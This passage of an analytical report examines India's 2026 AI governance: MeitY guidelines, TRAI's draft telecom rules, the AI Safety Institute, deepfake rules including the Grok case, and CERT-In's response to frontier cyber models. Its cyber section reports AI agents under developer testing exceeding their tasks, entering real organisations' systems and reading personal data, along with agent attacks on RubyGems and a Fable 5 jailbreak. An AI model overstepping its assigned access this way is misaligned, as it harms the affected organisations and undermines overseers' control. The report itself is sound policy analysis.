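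An official MeitY summary dated 15 February 2026 gives a partial account of progress. The national data platform had grown from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500, and the government had amended its internet rules to cover AI-generated media. But the summary listed the Governance Group, the expert committee, the risk framework and the incident database as still to be established. It also listed as pending a master circular telling companies which existing laws apply to AI, which would have been a relatively easy way to help small deployers.

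The action plan sorts these steps into short, medium and long term but gives no dates, so nobody can show that the government is late on any of them. It lists laying the groundwork for the incident database under the short term and running it under the medium term.

The summary also counted India's cyber response team, its cybercrime centre and its agency for critical infrastructure as existing protection against AI risks. These bodies should be useful against hackers who use AI. They are less suited to harms that don't involve an attack, such as a credit model that works as its developer intended but rejects too many applicants from one caste.

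### The telecom regulator's draft

Sector regulators have to turn the principles into instructions that companies can follow, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is the clearest example so far. In 2023, according to Entrepreneur India, TRAI recommended a statutory authority to regulate AI across all sectors and legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. The committee instead left regulation to the existing regulators, and TRAI then began writing guidance for the telecom industry.

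Two weeks before the Accord, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, asked telecom operators to assess risks, keep logs of decisions and test models before deployment, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He also wanted them to prepare for automated decisions that go wrong, for example by making sure staff can quickly override a decision and services continue if the AI fails. He worried too that fraud filters could wrongly flag legitimate customers.

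TRAI published draft guidelines on 30 October. Their stated purpose is to implement the national Guidelines consistently in the telecoms sector (Prokerala, *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks*, 2026). The draft would apply to authorised telecoms companies. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) lists Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL among those affected.

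In *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, Kumar (2026) explained that each operator would set up a board-approved AI governance and safety committee and put a senior executive in charge. The operator would classify every AI system as high, medium or low risk by its importance to the network and its possible effect on consumers. A system that manages network traffic could count as high risk because one wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area. Before using any system, the operator would check that it works correctly and reliably and gives fair results. Staff would then monitor it and step in when it made a mistake, and the committee would review the company's systems at least once a financial year.

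The draft also addresses India's position as a deployer of AI. It would make operators answerable for all the AI they use, including systems they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). As with banks, meeting this requirement will be easier for a company as large as Airtel, which can demand test results in its contracts, than for a small internet provider.

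Operators would have to report serious failures to the regulator, which goes further than the penalty-free reporting in the national Guidelines. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) specified that these are incidents of critical and high severity. The draft does not yet set a reporting deadline, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. The deadline matters because a report within hours might help another operator that uses the same software, while a report after a month would mostly be useful for statistics.

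The risk classes may also be too lenient. Kumar gave a chatbot that answers routine customer questions as an example of a lower-risk system. That is sensible for the network, but a chatbot that misstates the price of a data plan in Bhojpuri could mislead thousands of people who can't easily check, the users Khanna was worried about. An annual review would also be slow for a chatbot whose developer changes the underlying model every few months.

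The draft currently has no legal force. Comments were originally due by 27 November, but TRAI extended the deadline, and its website still showed the consultation as open on 5 December. TRAI can issue binding regulations and directions under its founding law, but it labelled this draft "draft guidelines" and several of its other consultations this year "draft regulations". This suggests a softer instrument, although some headlines called the rules strict and mandatory. Telecoms companies need government authorisation to operate, so they would probably take even non-binding guidance from TRAI more seriously than an unlicensed startup would take the same text from MeitY.

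In finance, the RBI committee whose principles MeitY adapted also advised regulators to tolerate a first, one-off AI error. For military systems, India told the United Nations in October 2026 that it had developed its own framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, based on principles such as reliability, safety and transparency, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

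### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates the work, and universities and other research institutions do much of it. The committee recommended a dedicated secretariat for the hub and gave the Institute the tasks of testing AI systems, drafting standards, assessing risks, training officials, and representing India in the international network of safety institutes.

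Funding for these tasks looks modest. When the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it allotted 20.46 crore rupees (about 2.5 million dollars), or 0.2 per cent of the Mission's budget, to the Safe and Trusted AI programme, which includes the Institute. The allotment predates the Institute, so the Institute may have more to spend now. Still, Britain gave the body that became its AI safety institute 100 million pounds in initial funding in 2023, roughly fifty times as much.

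The programme began funding research before the Institute existed, selecting eight projects in October 2024 on subjects such as machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data), reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Five more followed in 2025, including a detector for faked voices, a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, and a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Most of these projects produce tools and methods that others can use to test models, but a bank or a regulator would still need someone to run the tests on the particular model it wants to buy.

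On 1 October 2026, twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, Hindustan Times ran its opinion article under the headline "India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute". Taken literally, the headline is wrong, but it makes more sense given the article's definition of a safety institute, which covers both checking models for dangers and developing better ways to measure those dangers. The British institute fits that definition. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model they had tested before its release.

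A network of universities is a reasonable way to study many languages and kinds of bias, because the expertise is already spread around the country, but testing a frontier model before release would be harder with this arrangement. The developer would have to trust the testers with an unreleased product, perhaps for only a week or two. The testers would need secure computers and staff who could drop other work, while researchers on project grants usually have students to supervise and papers to finish.

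People in the field also saw a shortage of testing capacity. In Business Standard's September article, Mangalwedhe said the ability to test AI systems independently was needed more urgently than another set of principles. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), an August column in the same newspaper, had already argued for stronger evaluation and oversight. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that testers use to compare models. Without them, an Indian institute would largely repeat tests that others had designed for their own users.

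The government describes the Institute more favourably. In his foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, wrote that it "provides the critical technical expertise" for research, draft standards and safety testing. The main text is worded more cautiously and mostly sets out what the Institute "should" do. MeitY's February summary listed the Institute among the new institutions that the Guidelines recommend establishing, and repeated the committee's request for adequate resources. The opinion writer's headline is understandable, since the government's own summary could leave a reader unsure whether the Institute was already operating.

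Three days after the October call, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, asked for wider consultation on AI safety rules and said India had to be part of the talks. India would have more influence in such talks if it brought its own test results.

The Institute also lacks a regulator's powers. Under the Guidelines, it advises ministries and companies but cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Padmanabhuni told Business Standard that India needed an independent regulator "with actual teeth" for high-risk and frontier AI, able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. A California developer with tens of millions of Indian users would have a strong reason to cooperate, though it might ignore such an order if India were a small market.

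### How much of the October call was new

Much of the call repeats what the committee had recommended eleven months earlier.

| Demand in October 2026 | What the Guidelines already had | What the demand adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests by the Institute and voluntary standards for companies | A check before every launch |
| Independent audits | Third-party audits as one way to show voluntary compliance | Audits as a standard part of an Indian commitment |
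| Reporting of serious problems | A national incident database with penalty-free reporting | Possibly a duty to report |
| Named people who answer for risks | Accountability according to a company's function | Responsibility for individuals |
| AI that works in Indian languages and cultures | Local datasets, and complaint channels in several languages | Little |
| No exploitation of users' lack of knowledge | Clear explanations and public awareness campaigns | A limit on what companies may do |
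| The same rules for foreign and Indian developers | Guidance for anyone developing or deploying AI in India | An explicit demand for equal treatment |
| Continued access to frontier models | Access to computing power, data and models in general | A condition on international safety rules |

Rediff reported that the experts preferred a mix of voluntary and binding measures, which is also close to the committee's plan to start with voluntary measures and make some mandatory later. Their wish to involve academia and civil society is similarly close to the committee's plan. Someone who read only the Deccan Chronicle headline might reasonably have assumed that India was starting from nothing.

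Among the new demands, Mandal's call for named individuals would probably change companies' behaviour most. An executive named as responsible has a personal reason to ask whether anyone has tested the system, and TRAI's draft comes close by putting a senior executive at the head of each operator's committee. Khanna's demand for a rule against exploiting people's ignorance also goes beyond the Guidelines. The committee wanted to inform users, which helps people who have the time and education to use the information. Khanna's rule would also protect those who don't, although a regulator would have to decide how to distinguish exploitation from persuasion.

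Gopalan's demand exposes an ambiguity in the Guidelines, which address people "involved in developing or deploying AI systems in India". It is unclear whether this includes a company that trains its model in California and sells access to it in Bengaluru. Some of the laws behind the Guidelines reach further. The data protection act, for example, also covers foreign companies that handle personal data to offer goods or services to people in India, but it would not oblige a foreign developer to test its model for dangerous behaviour or share the results.

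Mandal's list repeats the demands for audits and an incident database, which also suggests that the Guidelines had not yet led to routine audits or a working database.

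## Deepfakes and India's rules on synthetic media

Deepfakes are one of the individual harms on the experts' list, and India has regulated them more firmly than most other AI risks. In February 2026, MeitY imposed legal duties concerning realistic synthetic media on online platforms and providers of AI tools. A platform that neglects these duties can lose its immunity for what its users post.

### The evidence of harm

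Official figures are a poor guide to how common deepfakes are because they do not separate them from other unlawful content online. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee on the empowerment of women published a report on cybercrime. According to ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026), the committee said the home ministry's cybercrime centre had sent platforms more than 141,000 links for removal since launching Sahyog, a portal that police and other agencies use to send removal notices. That total covers notices about every kind of unlawful content.

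The platforms' figures on sexual images have the same weakness. X told the committee it received 355 complaints from Indian users about sensitive adult content between April 2024 and May 2025, and acted on 83. That may be because X was slow to help or because many of the complaints lacked merit. Facebook removed about 2 million pieces of nudity and sexual content in March 2025 alone and found 97 per cent of them itself, which suggests that complaints reveal only a small part of the problem.

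Evidence on fraud is weaker still. The home ministry told Parliament that Indians reported losing about 22,845 crore rupees (some 2.7 billion dollars) to cyber fraud in 2024. That figure comes from victims' complaints and combines losses from voice cloning, ordinary phishing and fake investment schemes. Victims may not know that a caller's voice was synthetic, and the police may not know either, since some frontline stations struggle to detect deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *Summary Of The Fourth Report Of The Parliamentary Committee*.

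In a controlled test during the 2024 general election, the campaign groups Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 AI-manipulated political advertisements to Meta, which approved 14 of them within 24 hours. Prasanth Raju, an advocate at the Bombay High Court, cited the test in Bar and Bench's *The Meta episode* (2026). The test could not measure how many real deepfakes voters saw or whether any of them changed a vote.

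### The Grok case

MeitY responded most strongly to a case involving Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X. Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok to make sexualised images of women, and the results appeared on X. Some also set up fake accounts to share such images, according to News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service.

On 2 January, MeitY wrote to X, telling it to stop the creation and spread of the material at once, suspend or delete offenders' accounts, and audit how Grok processes prompts and generates images. Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy* reported that X had 72 hours to explain what it had done. X's reply also had to describe the role of its chief compliance officer in India, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content*. The ministry warned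 that X could lose its immunity and face action under several criminal laws.

X had replied by 8 January, but the ministry was reportedly dissatisfied and asked for more, as Mondaq's *Concerns Mount Around AI Guardrails As Grok Goes On An Undressing Spree* (2026) noted. The reply was long and set out X's policies, but a news report carried by LexisNexis said it left out what X had taken down and how it would prevent a repeat. By 11 January X had removed the images the government had flagged and deleted 600 accounts, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026). Government sources said X had accepted its mistake and promised to follow Indian law.

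MeitY got a foreign company to act within nine days, without going to court and before the February rules existed. This gives some support to the view in the Guidelines that existing law can deal with many AI harms. However, the account of the outcome comes mostly from unnamed officials, and X's assurance that it had improved its safeguards is weaker evidence than an outside test of Grok. The women in the images also had to rely on a ministry noticing the problem after it had spread.

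### What the February rules require

MeitY (2026) published the new rules on 10 February, and they took effect ten days later. They amend the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which bind intermediaries such as social media platforms.

The rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images and video that someone has created or altered with a computer so that they appear real. The material must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for real. This covers a cloned voice or a realistic video of a riot that never happened, but not an obvious cartoon of a politician. The definition also excludes text written by AI, as the law firm Freshfields pointed out in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. A fabricated press statement therefore falls outside the new duties unless it comes with a fake recording or image.

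MeitY also excluded routine editing that does not change the meaning of a recording, such as colour correction or noise reduction. Good-faith teaching materials and translations are exempt too, unless someone uses the exemption to produce a false document. The ministry clarified after the rules came out that not every use of AI in editing needs a label, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026).

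An intermediary whose service can create or spread synthetic media must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. All other synthetic media needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start.

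The intermediary must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file itself) or a similar marker, as far as technically feasible. A unique identifier should show which company's system made or altered the file. The intermediary must not offer users a way to remove the label or the metadata. If a faked recording of a bank manager spread online, investigators could in principle trace it to the service that produced it.

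Social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India have additional duties. Before publishing anything, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic material. A platform that knowingly allows synthetic media that breaks the rules counts as having failed in its duty of care.

The deadlines for handling complaints and orders are much shorter than before, and they apply to other unlawful content as well as deepfakes.

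| What the intermediary receives | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

An intermediary that fails in these duties risks losing safe harbour, its immunity under section 79 of the Information Technology Act. The amendments do not set a fine for missing a deadline. As Raju explained in Bar and Bench, a court decides whether an intermediary has lost its immunity, and does so for particular content, not the whole platform. Anyone suing or prosecuting the intermediary would still have to show that the content broke some other law.

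The rules apply less clearly to AI companies that are not social networks. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service it provides and what it does. If an image generator is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour to lose, and it may not have the labelling duties either. MeitY could remove much of this uncertainty by saying which kinds of generator the rules are meant to cover.

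### A fake video of a minister

Suppose someone uploads a video to a large platform at 9:00 on a Monday, and the video appears to show a minister announcing a freeze on savings accounts. The platform must first ask whether the video is synthetic. The uploader says no, and the platform's tools check the answer but fail to detect the fake, so the video appears without a label. If the tools had detected it, a label would not have been enough, because the platform must try to block false and deceptive depictions of real people.

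At 10:00 the minister's office complains of impersonation, and the platform has two hours, until noon, to take the video down. At 10:30 a viewer reports the video as misleading, which by itself would give the platform until 22:30 on Tuesday. At 11:00 an authorised official sends a notice with reasons, and the platform must comply by 14:00. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers on the amendments, uses the same times for a notice about a deceptive video.

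The earliest deadline comes from the minister's complaint, so the rules work best for someone who learns of a fake quickly and knows how to complain. A minister has staff to find fakes and file complaints, while a schoolteacher in a small town may not hear about a fake video of herself for days. If the viewer's complaint had been the only one, the minister's video could have stayed up for a day and a half. A platform that discovers the fake itself must act "expeditiously", but the rules do not set a time limit for this in hours.

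After removing the video, the platform may suspend the uploader's account, without destroying evidence the police might need. Where the law allows, it may also have to tell the minister who uploaded the video.

Copies are harder to deal with. Large platforms must use technical tools to find material identical to what they removed after a court order or an official notice. The 11:00 notice would therefore help against exact copies, but someone would have to find a cropped or re-recorded version and complain again.

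### Enforcement so far

The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that it had not taken action against any intermediary for failing to comply. When a platform was late or did nothing, the cybercrime centre contacted its representative and held meetings, ThePrint reported. The committee published its report only a month after the new deadlines took effect, so its findings mostly concern the old ones. It found that harmful content often stayed up for long periods despite the old deadlines. If platforms could miss a deadline of 24 or 36 hours without consequences, a shorter one may not change much by itself.

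The committee wanted MeitY to audit the large platforms regularly and penalise those that fell short. This is close to Mandal's demand for independent audits, and would also produce figures on how quickly platforms respond. In August Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, defended the rules in the lower house of Parliament by pointing to the shorter deadlines and the labelling duties, according to ProKerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Figures on how often platforms meet those duties would be a better defence than the duties themselves.

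Some of the most prominent threats to remove platforms' safe harbour in 2026 did not involve deepfakes. In April ThePrint reported that the government had told the Delhi High Court that X was "liable to lose" its protection for failing to act on posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub. In July Meta restricted a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi on Facebook for several hours. Another parliamentary committee called the removal an "attack on democracy" and gave Zuckerberg three days to apologise, according to NDTV's *PM Modi Video Removal Row*. If he refused, it wanted the government to consider withdrawing Meta's immunity. The committee received the apology. Under section 79, neither the committee nor the government could have ended the immunity by its own decision.

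### Wrongful removal and free speech

The Modi video also shows the risk of platforms removing too much. Two or three hours leave little time for a person to decide whether a clip is a deepfake or a lawful parody, so platforms may rely more on automated systems, as Singh (2026) pointed out in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. The February rules also give platforms a reason to favour removal, because they don't lose their immunity for taking down material to comply with the rules, but they might lose it for leaving unlawful material up.

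K.A. Shaji, a journalist in Kerala, reported that a platform restricted his post containing a picture of two opposition politicians and student protesters. According to the notice, the restriction came from an automated system that the platform had set up to meet requirements under the IT Rules. Shaji removed the students and their placards from the picture, but the restriction came back. Raju argued in Bar and Bench that such a notice is useless to the user because it omits the rule and whether the government had ordered the restriction. He wanted platforms to give specific reasons, restore lawful posts by a fixed deadline, and publish how often their systems wrongly restrict political content in each Indian language.

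The Shaji and Modi cases show that automated removal affects lawful posts, though neither proves that the rules on synthetic media caused the mistake. The shorter deadlines probably make such mistakes more common. A user whose post is removed may wait up to seven days for an answer to a complaint, by which time a post about a protest has lost most of its value.

The government's main reply is that harmful material spreads too fast for the old deadlines; officials told Singh that 36 hours was too long once something had gone viral. That argument is persuasive for sexual deepfakes, because the harm to the victim grows every hour and lawful uses are rare. It is much less persuasive for political speech, because a court or a careful moderator may need more than three hours to tell satire from deception. MeitY could have kept the short deadline for intimate images and allowed more time for disputed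 political material.

Others object to who can order removals. The comedian Kunal Kamra told the Bombay High Court that ordinary policemen were directing platforms to take down whatever they found objectionable (Benwal, 2026, *Ordinary Policemen Directing Content Take Down*). MeitY presented its 2025 changes to removal notices as added safeguards (*Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*, 2025). Under the current text, an officer who issues a police notice must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general and have written authorisation. This answers part of Kamra's complaint if the police follow the rule, though the decision still rests with a police officer rather than a judge.

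Agencies sent more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms through the Sahyog portal between October 2024 and October 2025, according to data cited in The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog Portal* (2026). The Karnataka High Court upheld the portal in September 2025. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted the remaining high court cases, including Kamra's, while it considered the government's request to hear them together. Until it rules, platforms have to work with a removal system whose legality is disputed.

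In March, MediaNama (2026), a news site on technology policy, filed a freedom of information request to find out whether MeitY had consulted anyone about the three-hour limit. The ministry had consulted publicly on an earlier draft of the rules and accepted at least one objection, dropping a requirement that a label cover 10 per cent of the picture.

### Stripped labels and private messages

The rules stop companies from offering a button that removes the label, but a user can still crop the picture or record the screen with another phone. The new recording will not carry the original metadata. Someone who wants to deceive people can also make a fake using an open-weight model at home, with no intermediary to add a label. Labelling therefore works mainly on people who use ordinary services and are willing to follow the rules.

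As a partial remedy, MeitY published a draft in April that would require the label to stay visible for the whole length of a video, ThePrint reported. This would make the label harder to remove by cutting the opening seconds, though cropping the picture could still remove it. The ministry took comments until 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation* (2026). In August an official said MeitY might separately introduce a rule making its advisories and codes of practice binding on intermediaries, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry could then tighten its demands without amending the rules each time, which would be quicker but would give users and companies less chance to object.

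The government is also funding detection tools. According to ProKerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), Prasada told Parliament in July that it had approved 13 projects for deepfake detection, including Saakshya, a system from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. The number for deepfakes is probably smaller, because 13 is also the total for the IndiaAI Mission's whole safety programme, which covers other subjects.

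Private messaging is a larger gap. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company cannot read them or check a forwarded video as a public platform can. Moderators may never have a chance to see a fake voice message from a "relative" who urgently needs money.

The 2021 rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government lawfully orders it, and the February amendments make clear that this covers synthetic media. WhatsApp has challenged the requirement in court, arguing that tracing senders would break encryption for everyone. If the government wins, tracing would help the police find a fraudster only after the money has gone, and the trail may end at a phone abroad. Awareness campaigns could help earlier by teaching people to call the relative back. The government's cybersecurity workshops had reached about 1.1 million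 people by July, less than 0.1 per cent of the population.

### Does India lack a framework for deepfakes?

The Accord does not cover deepfakes, but India's own rules do. If India had simply copied the Accord, its users would have less protection from deepfakes than they have now. The experts were right that deepfakes need domestic rules, although India had written those rules before the experts spoke.

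Little in those rules is specific to India, however. China has required visible and embedded labels on AI-generated material since September 2025. An American law passed that year gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without consent. India sets much shorter deadlines, but its rules address the same harms with mostly the same remedies.

The rules do little about the conditions that the experts said made India different. Platforms must tell users about their obligations in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, so a notice in English alone is enough. The rules also do not specify a language for labels. A listener who speaks no English may not understand an English disclosure played before a cloned voice.

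Vaishnaw has promised to make deepfakes a focus of his consultation paper. Regular audits of the existing duties would probably help more than adding new ones. A fixed deadline for restoring lawful posts would make the short removal deadlines easier to defend. MeitY could also ask platforms to report synthetic media separately from other unlawful content, which would give the government its first real measure of whether the February rules work.

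## Cyberattacks and India's access to frontier models

On 15 October 2026, eleven days after the call, the government's Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) reported break-ins by AI agents, an example of the cyber risk the experts had warned about. CERT-In published the warning in its *Advisories* and rated it "critical". In some incidents, agents that AI developers were testing went beyond their assigned tasks, accessed the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. In others, criminals used freely available agent tools to attack Indian organisations for money.

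None of the organisations that the developers' agents entered had noticed the intrusions. CERT-In learned of these cases only because the developers reviewed their own records and chose to report what they found.

### How frontier models changed the risk

Attackers used to need skilled people at every stage, from finding a flaw in a program to moving through the victim's network. Frontier models can now do much of that work by themselves. CERT-In had already warned on 26 April that these models could find flaws and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*.

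Britain's AI Security Institute measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to an Anthropic statement in Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. A simulation is usually easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching for intruders, but real attacks in India have also sped up. CERT-In found that agents in the criminal campaign had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, so an attack could finish before a bank's staff read their overnight alerts in the morning.

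Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June, the first 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic said the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and installing the repairs.

CERT-In also noted that the weaknesses behind the recent agent incidents were conventional, such as login details left where outsiders could find them. This means that companies can fix such weaknesses without a frontier model, but also that access to better models would not by itself have kept the agents out.

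Indian industry was uneasy well before the advisory. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models were behind the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) recounts a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

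### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The company reasoned that a model good at finding flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Free Press Journal reported that fewer than ten were Indian, a mix of public and private bodies, and that nobody had named them.

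On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

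The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

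Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and it is hard to judge who was right without the government's evidence. But even if the jailbreak was serious, a ban by nationality was a poor remedy. An American criminal could have used the method as easily as a foreign criminal, and security staff at an Indian bank would have lost a tool they were using for defence.

The shutdown was temporary, and by November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2. Few Indian companies can have come to depend on a model within three days of its release, so the immediate damage was probably small, but the precedent matters more. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. Tata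 Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees. A similar order covering the models those employees use every day could interrupt work for clients in dozens of countries.

### Whether Indian defenders could use the best models

For most of 2026, only a few Indian organisations had any chance of using the most capable cyber model. Those that Anthropic selected in June had to meet its security requirements before they could start. Financial technology companies that had asked for controlled access were still waiting for an answer in mid-June, according to *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026).

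The government was also waiting for access. On 13 July MeitY's S. Krishnan said India was negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, and that American export controls remained a hurdle. Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up an isolated "war room" where staff used other models to look for flaws and practise fixing them. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) put these models at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. It did not explain how the figure was calculated, so the figure does not necessarily mean that the models find two out of every three flaws.

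CERT-In gained access to Mythos by early November, about seven months after Anthropic's first partners. Ministry sources told PTI that the agency would feed material into the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. CERT-In began with limited data in an isolated environment. This caution is sensible because a list of unrepaired flaws in government software would be very valuable to an attacker.

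Everyone else had to use publicly available models, which were still useful. A cybersecurity partner at the consultancy EY India told Kawale and Panda that financial institutions could start by checking their internet-facing systems with any capable frontier model. Anthropic also sold a security product, built on its public models, that scanned code and suggested fixes.

*Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Claude gained data residency in India in August after growing demand from Indian organisations. Customers can now keep their data in the country, which helps a bank comply with rules on where it keeps its data. But it would not protect the bank from another American order, which Anthropic would have to obey wherever the servers were.

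### What Indian authorities did

CERT-In has stronger powers than the IndiaAI Safety Institute. It can demand reports of cyber incidents and issue directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, according to the law firm JSA (2026). Anyone who ignores a direction can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. Since 2022, companies and public bodies have had to report many kinds of incident, including attacks on AI systems, to the agency within six hours.

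On 25 May CERT-In published *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), a 38-page guide to defending against AI-assisted attacks. It repeats the six-hour duty and adds software repair times that are much shorter than many organisations are used to. These times are "indicative", so missing one is not an offence in itself.

| What an organisation should do | Time allowed | Force |
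|---|---|---|
| Report a cyber incident to CERT-In | 6 hours | Binding rule |
| Deal with a flaw that attackers already use, in a vital internet-facing system | 12 hours, where feasible | Recommendation |
| Deal with a critical flaw that outsiders can reach | 1 day | Recommendation |
| Deal with a critical flaw in a high-value internal system | 3 days | Recommendation |
| Deal with another high-severity flaw | 5 days | Recommendation |
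| Complete a board-approved check of defences against frontier AI | End of June 2026 | Instruction from the RBI to the firms it regulates |

The six-hour reporting deadline starts when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it. The organisations in the October advisory had noticed nothing, so their deadline could not start until someone told them. A shorter deadline would not have helped because they needed better detection, which is harder to achieve through law.

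Security executives made a similar point in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). Ganesh Iyer of Trellix said companies buying AI-based defences should ask for proof that the system can spot misuse of a valid login. Sunil Sharma of Sophos wanted companies to give every AI agent its own identity and only the access it needs, as they would a new employee. Both firms sell security products, but the advice follows directly from CERT-In's findings.

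The RBI gave banks and the other firms it regulates until the end of June to find the gaps in their defences and agree a plan with dates for closing them. Kawale and Panda, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the exercise includes AI-led tests of the firms' systems. Firms under SEBI, the securities regulator, also had to assess their defences for gaps. The RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the central bank was fully prepared. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because banks rarely publish the results of security tests.

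Fast repairs also carry risks in finance. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment network, handled more than 21 billion transactions in December 2025, according to the government's press office, PIB. At that rate, a hasty repair that took the network down for an hour could stop some 28 million payments, so engineers have good reason to test a repair before installing it, even with a 12-hour target. CERT-In also runs a response team for the financial sector, which shares warnings between institutions so that one bank's discovery can help the others.

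Repairing software does little to stop attacks that fool people or identity checks. The OECD's *AI-Driven Trust-Based Cyberattacks Target Indian Financial Sector* (2026) summarised a July report in which Indian cyber agencies described a surge of such attacks, including deepfake impersonation and fraudulent business emails. A call from a cloned voice can trick a clerk into transferring money even if the bank's code has no flaws, so the bank would do better to require a second person to confirm the transfer.

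MeitY, which oversees CERT-In, led the negotiations over access and left most of the detailed rules to sector regulators. Ministry sources told PTI in November that rules could be tighter in critical infrastructure, but that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". This fits the approach in the Guidelines and is reasonable for cyber defence, since a power grid needs stricter controls than a clothing shop. But attackers can reach larger firms through smaller ones, for which CERT-In has published a separate list of 15 basic controls.

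### Do Velamakanni's two aims conflict?

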